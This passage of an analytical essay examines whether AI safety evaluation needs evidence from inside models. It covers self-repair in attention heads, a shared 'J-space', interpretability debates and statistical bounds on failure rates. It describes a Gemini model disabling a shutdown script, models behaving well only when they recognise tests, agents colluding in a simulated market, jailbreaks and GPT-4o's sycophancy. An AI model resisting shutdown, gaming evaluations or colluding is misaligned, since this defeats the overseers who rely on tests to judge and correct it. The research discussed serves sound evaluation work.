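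A different defence starts from reasoning models, language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This reasoning often contains questions, objections and changes of mind, and can read like a discussion among several people. The speakers aren't components, even if each could be credited with views of its own, because one set of weights produces all of them. The discussion is behavioural evidence, since a reader can follow it without examining the network. To show that the speakers correspond to parts of the network, researchers would have to find a separate group of components behind each speaker and show that altering that group changes only that speaker's contributions.

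### Compensation and changes of role

Networks often compensate for a missing component, much as colleagues cover for someone who is away from work. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed attention heads one at a time from several models, replacing each head's output with what it had produced on unrelated text. For Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, they did this over a million tokens. They measured how much each head directly raised the score of the correct next token, and how far the score fell without it. If a head contributes 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. The network compensated in this way for many heads in the later layers, though usually only partly and by amounts that varied greatly from one token to the next. In some cases the model did better without the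 head.

Because other parts can compensate for a removed part, a small change after removal doesn't show that the part did little. However, this compensation only superficially resembles colleagues helping one another. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of it to a normalisation step, which divides the network's running total of activity by a measure of that total's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the total, so the network divides by a smaller number and the other parts' contributions come out larger, even when no later component has changed what it does.

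Components also exchange roles during training. Tigges and colleagues tracked Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, the model had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which picked the next item in a series (such as Friday after Thursday), lost that role near the end of training, just as a different head took it up. Performance remained steady through these changes.

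The method for choosing the name seems to have survived these changes. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred twice, others use this to direct attention away from "John", and a third group raises the score of "Mary" or lowers that of "John". After this circuit formed, Tigges and colleagues' measures of how much each step mattered didn't change dramatically. They tracked the steps through training for this task only, and they warn that the results may differ for harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

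A defender of the analogy can say that societies work this way too. A bank stays open as its tellers come and go, and nobody can be a teller without a bank, so the whole defines people's roles as well. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) uses a theory from organisation studies in which even what people regard as rational depends on the institutions around them. In markets, for instance, the norm is self-interest, while in families it is loyalty. If the theory is right, people are less independent of the whole than individualists assume, which makes them more like components.

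This seems to me the best defence of the analogy, and it is right about roles.

But a teller who leaves the bank takes memories, skills and wants to the next job, and these help explain what the teller does there. An attention head has only its weights, and if it stops copying names, it does so because training has changed them. The comparison with a bank also helps holists more than individualists. If the bank's work continues whoever the tellers are, List and Spiekermann's condition implies that an explanation should cite the roles rather than the particular tellers. By the same reasoning, an explanation of how the model chooses "Mary" should cite the steps rather than the particular heads.

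### A shared workspace

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have found evidence for a unit that many components share. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) starts from a neuroscience theory that the brain contains many specialised processes that run separately. In this theory, information becomes available for reasoning and speech when it enters a small "global workspace" that all the processes can read.

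To look for something similar in Claude, the researchers calculated how a slight change in the activations at one layer would shift the activations at the last layer, for the current token and later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts to remove effects specific to any one prompt. This gave them a direction for each token in the vocabulary that makes the model more likely to output that token at some point. They call the collection of these directions the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical term for a table of such effects.

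Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which four prompts asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France. In each case the researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and the model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. At least four different computations therefore used the same representation. The J-space holds perhaps a few dozen concepts at any moment and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. When the researchers deleted its most active contents throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

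The J-space is more like a published price than a person, because many parts of the network respond to it and many contribute to it. Expected inflation in the Lucas example was also this kind of quantity. The pattern for "China" explains all four answers, whereas the list of components that read it would probably differ between answers.

The researchers call their method approximate and incomplete. It mostly finds concepts that fit into a single token, and its results in roughly the first third of the layers are hard to interpret. There are also many ways to write an activation as a combination of these patterns, so the researchers have to decide how many patterns to allow, and the J-space is no more uniquely determined than the features of a sparse autoencoder. Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named the wrong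 language for a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the network as a whole, because it is spread across the weights and no single neuron or layer has it. He adds that nobody can simply infer such abilities from what the individual neurons do. But an ability that belongs to the whole can still be explained through its parts, as when a clockmaker explains how the cogs together tell the time. Deleting the J-space also damaged some abilities far more than others, which would be surprising if every ability depended equally on the whole network. Havlík's argument is a good reason not to credit an ability to one component, but a much weaker reason not to look for mechanisms.

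### Retraining and the Lucas critique

Lucas wanted economists to base their models on individuals because he expected tastes and technology to stay roughly the same when policy changed. Whether network components can provide a similarly stable base depends on what someone changes.

A model's weights stay the same when a developer writes new instructions for it, gives it a search tool or removes a filter. In this respect components are more stable than people, who may revise their expectations when they hear of a new policy. The activations will differ, but the network computes them by the same rules, so a good enough account of those rules would cover the new conditions too.

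Retraining changes a network's weights, as if a new tax also changed people's preferences. An attention head can lose its role while staying in the same place in the network, as happened in the Pythia models. Light retraining may leave most components nearly unchanged, but researchers have to check this in each case. Tigges and colleagues studied only the initial training, so the stability they found may not extend to a finished model that a customer trains further.

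Anthropic compared a model before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. In one example, a user mentions taking a dose of medication without seeming to know that it is dangerous. The patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" became active while the post-trained model was still processing the user's message, but in the earlier version they became active only once it had begun to write a reply. The J-space existed at both stages, but post-training changed when and how the network used it.

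Components are therefore not automatically the stable base that Lucas's argument requires. To ground claims about retraining, researchers have to find out what retraining leaves unchanged. This could be the steps of an algorithm, or a subspace that keeps its meaning while individual features appear and disappear. The training procedure may correspond more closely to Lucas's tastes and technology than any component does, because it determines how the components will change.

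### Recording and repeating

In other respects, components are much easier to study than people. Researchers with a copy of a network can record every activation that a prompt produces, then run the same prompt again with only one head changed. Rushing and Nanda's measurements depend on this, since they compare the model's scores on the same tokens with and without each head. Historians can't rerun 1789 with a solvent French crown to test whether debt caused the Revolution. Elster worried that a large-scale connection might be a coincidence, and researchers with access to the weights can check this more easily in a network than in a society.

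The results of such experiments can still mislead. Rushing and Nanda found that, because of the normalisation step, setting a head's output to zero sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though the head had been helping. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on zebra finches. When scientists briefly silence one region of the brain, the bird's song suffers at once, but when they destroy the region, the song recovers after a while. The brief silencing had also disrupted regions downstream. A scientist who had only silenced the region briefly might have concluded that the bird can't sing without it.

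### Groups of AI agents

The analogy with individuals works much better for AI agents, systems that use a model to plan, call tools and act over many steps. An observer can count the agents in a group without a theory of how the group works. Each agent has its own instructions and memory, and describing it as pursuing a goal often helps predict what it will do, whether or not it has aims in the full sense.

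Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, explicitly adopt a form of methodological individualism for groups of agents. They focus on local interactions, in which one agent's output becomes another's input. To explain a harmful pattern, they want researchers to state the rules of interaction precisely, run a group of agents under those rules, and see whether the pattern appears. In their scheme, as in Coleman's boat, rules and networks shape the situation each agent faces, the agents act, and their actions combine into a new pattern for the group.

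Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which competing agents divided a simulated market among themselves without instructions to collude. In another, a group developed a collective bias that its members didn't show when tested alone. Evaluators who tested each agent separately could miss both problems. The outcome may depend on which agents can see whose messages, the order in which they act and what they remember. Pierucci and colleagues varied the number of likes on each story and its position in their own simulation of a news feed, to find out which leads agents to converge on the same stories. Designers of real systems can change such conditions directly, so they have a practical reason to study how agents interact.

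They don't insist on reducing everything to individual agents, because the rules and the network are also causes. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, make a related point about evaluation. Tests of individual drones reveal little about what a swarm can do, so evaluators shouldn't assume that the single machine is the right thing to test.

Even here the match is imperfect, because many agents may run on copies of one model, and retraining that model would then change all of them at once. The agents may also make the same mistakes, whereas a group of different people would make different ones. The difficulty economists have in adding up varied individuals might be smaller for such a group, although copies of a model still behave differently when their instructions and memories differ. An account of how agents interact also needn't mention what is inside them, so a researcher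 could fully satisfy an individualist without examining any neurons.

### Mechanisms without individualism

Because the analogy fails, Weber's reason for looking inside a network no longer applies, but Elster's demand for mechanisms still does, since it never required parts that resemble people. An explanation of how a model comes to refuse dangerous requests can refer to heads, a circuit or the J-space, provided that experiments support it. Williams and colleagues deny that such research is reductionist, because mechanisms contain other mechanisms. One explanation can treat the firing of a brain neuron as a simple step while another explains the firing by ion channels, and both are equally mechanistic.

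Individualists know in advance that an explanation of a society must reach individual people. Critics of AI evaluations don't have a unit settled in advance, so they have to propose one, show that it produces the behaviour in question, and show that it will keep producing it under the change they are worried about. If the change is a new kind of prompt, the fact that the weights stay fixed is a good start, but retraining changes the weights, so there they need evidence from models examined both before and after.

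## Arguments for and against requiring evidence from inside a model

Researchers have used mostly essays and position papers to debate whether evaluators should have to supply evidence from inside a model. Experiments can show whether anyone is able to supply such evidence, but that is a separate question. Most researchers see some value in both tests of outputs and studies of internals. They disagree about what each can establish alone, and about what to rely on while the methods for studying internals are still immature.

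### Same score, different mechanism

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give a common argument for looking inside, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A sound method and a shortcut can do equally well on every test.
2. The shortcut will fail in some conditions where the sound method would succeed.
3. The test results therefore don't settle how a model will behave in those conditions.
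4. A trustworthy account of the mechanism would help to settle it, so evaluators should examine mechanisms as well as scores.

Philosophers call this an underdetermination argument, because the evidence fits several hypotheses that have different consequences. One of Lee and colleagues' examples is a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether one implies or contradicts the other. In popular datasets for this task, models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the sentences. So a high score might mean that a model compares the sentences, or only that it has learned which kinds of sentence tend to go with which answer.

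Scores leave such questions open, but further behavioural tests can in principle settle them. Researchers found the flaw in these datasets with a behavioural test, in which they hid one sentence and looked at the answers. If two mechanisms would lead to different behaviour in some condition, a test in that condition can tell them apart. Someone who only wants to predict behaviour has no need to distinguish mechanisms that would lead to the same behaviour everywhere. In practice, it is hard to know which tests to run, and an account of the mechanism would be valuable largely because it could help evaluators choose them.

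Lee and colleagues have this use in mind when they ask that interpretations be predictive. Even if nobody had thought of gender bias in translation, a researcher might notice that a model's representations of gender and of professions overlap, and write test sentences to check whether the overlap causes translation errors. They also want interpretations to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove them wrong, and reproducible, meaning that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and that the mechanism holds for new inputs.

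They use translation again to explain why these standards matter. The English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't indicate whether the doctor is a man, but a Spanish translation has to. Suppose researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession. If it responds to words that identify someone as a man, it isn't evidence of bias. When every doctor in the researchers' sentences is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron's activity fits both explanations. Internal evidence, like scores, can therefore fit more than one explanation. The remedy in both cases is to test new examples, such as sentences about a woman who is a doctor or a man who is a nurse.

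Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on reproducibility, falsifiability and prediction, and none meets all three standards. Probes come closest, with a yes for reproducibility and a maybe for the other two. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. Models that must base their answers on concepts chosen by experts pass on falsifiability but fail on prediction, and methods based on attention patterns fail all three. Lee and colleagues' case for evaluating models from the inside depends on methods that meet these standards, so it is a good reason to develop such methods but can't yet justify rejecting every evaluation that does without them.

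Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, start from the same problem but recommend better observation. They imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by finding shared values and the other by making threats. The discount doesn't distinguish them, but an observer can do so without a brain scan, by listening to the negotiation or by changing the situation and seeing what each negotiator does. Cherep and colleagues cite a study of walking robots in which a simple controller that repeats a fixed rhythm and ignores the robot's sensors was competitive with learned controllers on the usual tests. When the sensors became noisy, the learned controllers got much worse and the simple one kept working.

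Cherep and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour arises from its interaction with an environment, so evaluators have to study the two together. This is a sound objection to examining only the model, but it doesn't show that observing behaviour is enough. They call their programme complementary to research on models' internals, and they accept that failing to detect an ability doesn't establish its absence.

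### Finding failures one at a time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is mainly concerned with claims that a model lacks some flaw or dangerous ability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argues that there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks and that the only way to discover one is to try it. Testers can't conclude that none remain, however many they find and fix. He suggests that if developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

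This hope depends on how jailbreaks work. If they all succeed by suppressing the same refusal process, a check on that process would also cover jailbreaks that nobody has thought of. But if different jailbreaks take unrelated routes through the network, developers will have to find the routes one at a time and cannot be sure they have found them all, just as testers cannot be sure they have found every prompt. The argument therefore requires that a model have far fewer internal routes to a dangerous reply than prompts that lead to one, and only experiments can show whether it does.

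Judging by Amodei's figures, a full search of a model was still far off in 2025. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found 3% or less of them. Developers who searched those features for knowledge of pathogens might well find some, but if they found none, they would have learned very little about the rest.

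Amodei also argues that evaluators who look for deceit in what a model tells them are relying on the evidence that a deceitful model would falsify. He compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is obviously unreliable. The comparison fits interviews better than other tests, because evaluators can also give a model an opportunity to cheat and see whether it does. This works only if the model doesn't recognise the opportunity as a test, so Amodei's argument is most persuasive for models that might recognise such tests.

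Even Amodei wrote that it made no sense, at least at that stage, for governments to mandate internal examinations, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask companies to do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use such examinations to test models before release. He expected these examinations to diagnose problems reliably within 5 to 10 years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

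### Complexity and rare cases

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that this research will ever deliver what Amodei hopes for. They point out that when a system has countless weakly interacting parts, scientists usually study it at a higher level. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. AI models are such systems, and they often behave much as before when researchers remove whole layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should start from higher-level patterns instead of building up an explanation from neurons and circuits.

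The weather is a less helpful example than it seems, because forecasters' computer models do represent a mechanism, though one with very large parts. They divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them, rather than following molecules or simply extrapolating from past weather. Representation engineering, the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, also examines a model's internals. Researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to steer the model, for example to make it more honest. So Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, like the holist replies in social science, counts against insisting on small units but not against internal evidence, which they want more of.

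Their second argument is that an explanation short enough for people to use must leave out a great deal of what a model does. Such an explanation might be a paragraph long and take up less than a kilobyte, while the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, at least a billion times as much. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same work. A short explanation will mostly leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers. Danger often arises in those cases, so Hendrycks and Hiscott think such explanations are of little use for safety.

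This is convincing about explanations of everything a model does, but a safety claim usually concerns one kind of behaviour. A lift, for example, has a brake that grips the guide rails if the car moves too fast. That short explanation is enough to show why the car won't plunge if the cables snap, because the same part operates in all the dangerous cases. Engineers put the brake there on purpose, however, and a network may have nothing comparable. Whether it does is much the same question as whether all jailbreaks work through the same mechanism inside the network.

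The objection that short explanations lose rare cases also applies to aggregate evaluations, since a failure rate is an average that can hide those cases. Anyone who rejects short explanations for this reason should be at least as worried about aggregate scores.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past results in interpretability research. In 2021, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, and saw a compelling pattern, but it vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Those components accounted for less of the model's performance after a slight change in the task's format. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results.

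Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, answers such doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Some sceptics think that networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists continue to study. Others complain that the research has led to no improvements. Potts's counterexamples include studies of how transformers represent word position, which led to designs that can handle much longer texts.

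Potts's examples mostly show that studying internals helps people build better models. Evaluators need to know whether it also helps them find out if a model is safe, and Potts concedes that he had no success story of that kind as of August 2025. He cites OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had become extremely sycophantic. People detected this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or activations to find or fix the problem.

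Potts also says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large and varied teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest heavily in internal methods for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise and conditions become more adversarial. The plan is reasonable if the tests fail gradually and visibly. But if a model learned to behave well only when tested, its good scores would reassure evaluators when they most needed to change methods.

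### What an internal state means

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes explaining AI systems partly by what the systems believe and want, which he calls propositional interpretability. Researchers looking for beliefs typically start with a list of conditions that beliefs meet: they are mostly true, fit together, occur across many subjects, and guide what someone says. The researchers then train a probe on the model's activations for sentences labelled true or false, and check whether the pattern it finds meets these conditions.

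Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a state could meet the conditions without being a belief. It might be what philosophers call an acceptance. A defence lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, whatever she privately believes. Her acceptance guides what she says in court and fits with the rest of her case. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while an acceptance depends on practical stakes, so one would have to see her in other situations to tell the two apart. A probe trained on labelled sentences doesn't provide that comparison. It may not even be tracking truth, because "widely believed by experts" would fit the labels almost as well.

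Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience. Some fish produce a weak electric field to locate objects in the dark, and when two of them meet, they adjust their fields to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After observing the fish catching prey, they realised that such signals came mainly from other fish, whereas prey produced much narrower ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede conclude that research on language models should likewise start from behaviour, observed under different prompts, tools, conversation histories and training.

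Their objection matters most for claims that depend on the label. A filter that blocks dangerous replies works equally well whether the state it detects is a belief or an acceptance. A claim that a model is lying does depend on the label, because lying means asserting something one doesn't believe. Even then, researchers can combine the two kinds of evidence by varying the stakes and the available evidence, as Friedman and Duede recommend, and recording whether the probe's reading changes along with the model's answers.

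Friedman and Duede don't want anyone to abandon internal methods, but they expect these methods won't provide the largest part of the explanation. They also acknowledge that a system may behave differently when it detects that it is being observed, which is a serious difficulty for a method that begins with observation. The fish weren't trying to pass a test, so their example doesn't help with this difficulty.

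### Judging internal methods by their use

Williams and colleagues consider the contrast between mechanism and behaviour misleading. They borrow a description of scientists discovering mechanisms by looking "down, around and up", and argue that studying behaviour is part of this work. Behaviour shows researchers what needs explaining, and patterns of error can rule out some explanations. For instance, if a model adding long numbers makes most of its errors where it has to carry a digit, it probably works through the digits one at a time, and researchers can look for components that do this. If they are right, it would be a mistake to demand internal evidence that nobody has checked against behaviour. But an evaluator still needs to know when the internal evidence is good enough to use.

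*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging research on model internals by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind took a similar view in December 2025. They want researchers to choose a practical task that tracks a safety goal, try the simplest methods first, and adopt complicated ones only when those fail.

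Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. Nanda's team studied a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. They read the model's written reasoning and found signs that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its assigned problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

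The danger of this approach is that evaluators may accept success on the task in place of understanding. A lie detector that responds only when a model thinks something like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test made up of such cases and miss every subtler lie. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a related worry about tools that translate activations into ordinary language. Such a tool might report that a model was reasoning about being evaluated when nothing in the activations encodes this, and nobody can check the report by tracing each part of it back to the activations. The tool may still be useful, but the reason to trust it would be its score on past tests, so using it wouldn't free an evaluator from relying on scores.

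*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts Nanda's position with that of Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher. Gao wants to find circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and hopes that this deeper understanding will still apply when models change. Lucas had the same hope for economic models built on tastes and technology. Gao's concern is strongest for intervention claims, because a tool that works on today's model may fail after retraining, and evaluators can learn little about this risk from the tool's success on a practical task. Nanda's standard seems sufficient when the model stays fixed and evaluators can check the tool against realistic cases.

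### Medicine as a precedent

Medical researchers have long faced a similar choice, since they often know that a treatment works before they know how, or have a plausible mechanism but no proof that the treatment works. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes both statistics showing that the supposed cause and effect are correlated in the right way and evidence of a mechanism that could explain the connection. Either kind of evidence can mislead by itself. A correlation may be due to a hidden common cause, and an unnoticed mechanism may outweigh the one researchers have found.

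A trial of heart drugs shows how badly a plausible mechanism can mislead. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by randomly giving either a drug or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. According to Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs (8.3%) died during an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped this part of the trial early because of the excess deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer treat such patients solely to suppress the extra beats.

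The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as the doctors expected, but the doctors were wrong to assume that this would prevent deaths. Similarly, AI researchers who suppress a feature for deception know that they have changed something inside the model, but until they test its behaviour, they are only assuming that it will deceive people less.

But the trial also gives a reason to be cautious about test scores. Counting extra heartbeats was a convenient substitute for counting deaths, much as a benchmark is a convenient substitute for measuring harm. The trial settled the matter because it counted deaths. AI evaluators often can't measure the harms they worry about most, because those harms haven't happened and nobody would allow them to happen in a test.

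Russo and Williamson require statistics as well as a mechanism, so none of this refutes them. Their opponents deny that a mechanism is necessary. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) describes a "black box stance", on which epidemiologists can and should draw causal conclusions from their data without identifying the mechanism. Doctors often do this. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex John London applied the point to AI in 2019. He argued that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, good empirical support for a system's accuracy can matter more than the ability to explain its results.

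The black box stance works less well when conditions change. From 1795 the British navy prevented scurvy by giving its sailors lemon juice, without knowing that vitamin C was responsible. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less of the vitamin, and scurvy broke out on its Arctic expedition of 1875. The navy knew from long experience that lemon juice worked, but not which property of the juice mattered. Someone who knew the mechanism would have known what to check before switching fruit. Similarly, a developer who retrains a model after a successful evaluation may not know whether the retraining changed something the result depended on.

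Medicine also differs from AI evaluation in that a drug can't recognise a trial and change its effect. Patients and doctors can recognise one, so researchers use placebos and conceal who is receiving the drug. An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and running more tests doesn't solve this problem if the model can recognise all of them. The equivalent of concealment is to make tests indistinguishable from real use, for instance by replaying real users' requests. That is much harder for rare and dangerous situations, or for agents that can explore their surroundings and notice that something is fake.

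Someone who takes the black box stance in medicine therefore has a reason to want internal evidence about AI, though not necessarily a full mechanism. Researchers could look for signs in the activations that the model represents the test, suppress that representation, and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. If it stays the same, they have better grounds for relying on the test results, provided that the suppression worked. They would also have to check whether it changed anything else, because the heart drugs suppressed what they were meant to suppress and still did harm.

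## What mathematics shows about testing from outside and proving from inside

Mathematics can settle one part of this debate, namely how low a failure rate an evaluator can justify by testing alone. Suppose an evaluator runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the model passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% upper bound, the evaluator looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

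p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3/n for large n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true rate were higher than this, a clean run would be a fluke with a chance of less than one in twenty.

An evaluator who wants to claim "fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 requests" needs about 3,000 tests with no failures, but doesn't need to know anything about the network's parts. Rarer failures are harder to rule out. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003. If people then use the model 100 million times, the expected number of failures could still be as high as 30,000.

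| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Most failures to expect in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. Thirty thousand failures would be a nuisance if they were rude replies, but could be a catastrophe if each gave usable instructions for a pathogen.

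The calculation also assumes that the tests and the uses come from the same distribution. Suppose a model fails on every request in an unusual format, and 1 test in 10,000 has that format. An evaluator who runs 10,000 tests will miss the problem about 37% of the time. If a popular app later sends 1 request in 100 in that format, the failure rate rises to 1%, more than thirty times the bound. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that jailbreaks are an extreme case, because people choose those inputs for the bad outputs they produce.

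### When a model recognises some of the tests

A model that can recognise tests breaks the same assumption. Suppose the model fails at rate p, but only when it doesn't recognise that someone is testing it, and suppose it recognises a share r of the tests. The observed failure rate is then (1 − r)p. A clean run puts a bound on this product, so the bound on p itself becomes

p ≤ 3 / (n(1 − r)).

With 10,000 clean tests and r = 0.9, only about 1,000 of the tests were informative. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.0003 to 0.003, which allows 300,000 expected failures in 100 million uses. With r = 1, the tests give no bound, because a model that fails every real user would still pass every test.

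The evaluator can't determine r from the test scores. For example, one model might have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and never recognise a test, a second might have a rate of 1 in 1,000 and recognise 90% of tests, and a third might have a rate of 1 in 100 and recognise 99%. All three would fail 1 test in 10,000, so no number of further tests would distinguish them. To estimate r, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as failures in real use or signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning or activations. Researchers have measured such signs in released models.

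This formula assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If it does so in a share s of real uses, its failure rate in use is (1 − s)p, and the bound on that rate is 3/n multiplied by (1 − s)/(1 − r). When s equals r, the bound is again the ordinary 3/n. A model that suspects tests and real use equally often therefore causes no special difficulty, provided that its suspicion is unrelated to which requests would make it fail. The difficulty comes from the model's ability to tell tests from real use, which more realistic tests reduce even if the model still suspects both.

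The formula can also be too optimistic. A model might recognise few tests overall but nearly all the ones that matter, such as staged opportunities to cheat, which would make the low average r misleading. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours provably cannot be detected by any feasible amount of testing.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen yet

Plain sampling throws away information, since it records only whether each reply showed the unwanted behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimated the *elicitation probability* of each query, the probability that a reply to it shows that behaviour. Two jailbreaks may both fail on a single try even though one works one time in a billion and the other one time in fifty. The second is a warning that a pass-or-fail test would probably miss.

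Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If the most dangerous query in a set succeeds with probability e^(−x), then x falls by roughly the same factor each time the set becomes ten times larger. Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds with probability e^(−16), about 1 in 9 million, and the worst of 1,000 with probability e^(−8), about 1 in 3,000. Here x has halved, so the forecast is e^(−4), or 2%, for 10,000 queries and e^(−2), or 14%, for 100,000. An evaluator who had seen no harmful reply could still predict that someone would soon find a query that works fairly often. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values, a method they justify with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

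To check the method, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, for two released Claude models and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they give developers false confidence.

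Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and searched them for a revealing keyword. Their forecasts of whether some query would succeed in more than half of attempts were right 75% of the time. The researchers also found that even when no single query works often, many small probabilities can add up to a high chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

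This improves on counting failures and needs no access to activations. But Jones and colleagues assume that future queries resemble the test queries, and they checked forecasts only for increases of up to about a thousandfold. The method also depends on danger increasing gradually from one query to the next. If a model misbehaves only on one secret phrase, the other queries may not reveal it. And if the model recognises the tests, the measured elicitation probabilities will be too low, and so will the forecast.

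### Searching for failures or extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton tested whether activations could help estimate the probability of a very rare output. Both work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. A rare event was the model ranking one particular token as most likely when given random text of a certain kind, such as Python code or Spanish words. They found each event's true probability, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running the model about 4 billion times. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

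One approach was *importance sampling*, which searches for inputs that trigger the output and then corrects for having searched. Suppose one random input in a million triggers it. A researcher instead draws from a skewed distribution in which triggering inputs are 10,000 times as common, so about 1 draw in 100 succeeds. Counting each success as 1/10,000 of a success recovers the true rate of one in a million. Wu and Hilton chose the skewed distributions by calculating how each input token affected the target token's score. This requires the network's weights, but the estimate still relies on finding inputs that produce the output.

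The other approach needs no such inputs. Wu and Hilton recorded the activations just before the model's last step and split each into two pieces, one along a direction that favours the target token and the other containing everything else. They then combined the first piece from each run with the second piece from every other run, which turns 65,536 runs into over 4 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token. The method is accurate only if the two pieces are statistically independent.

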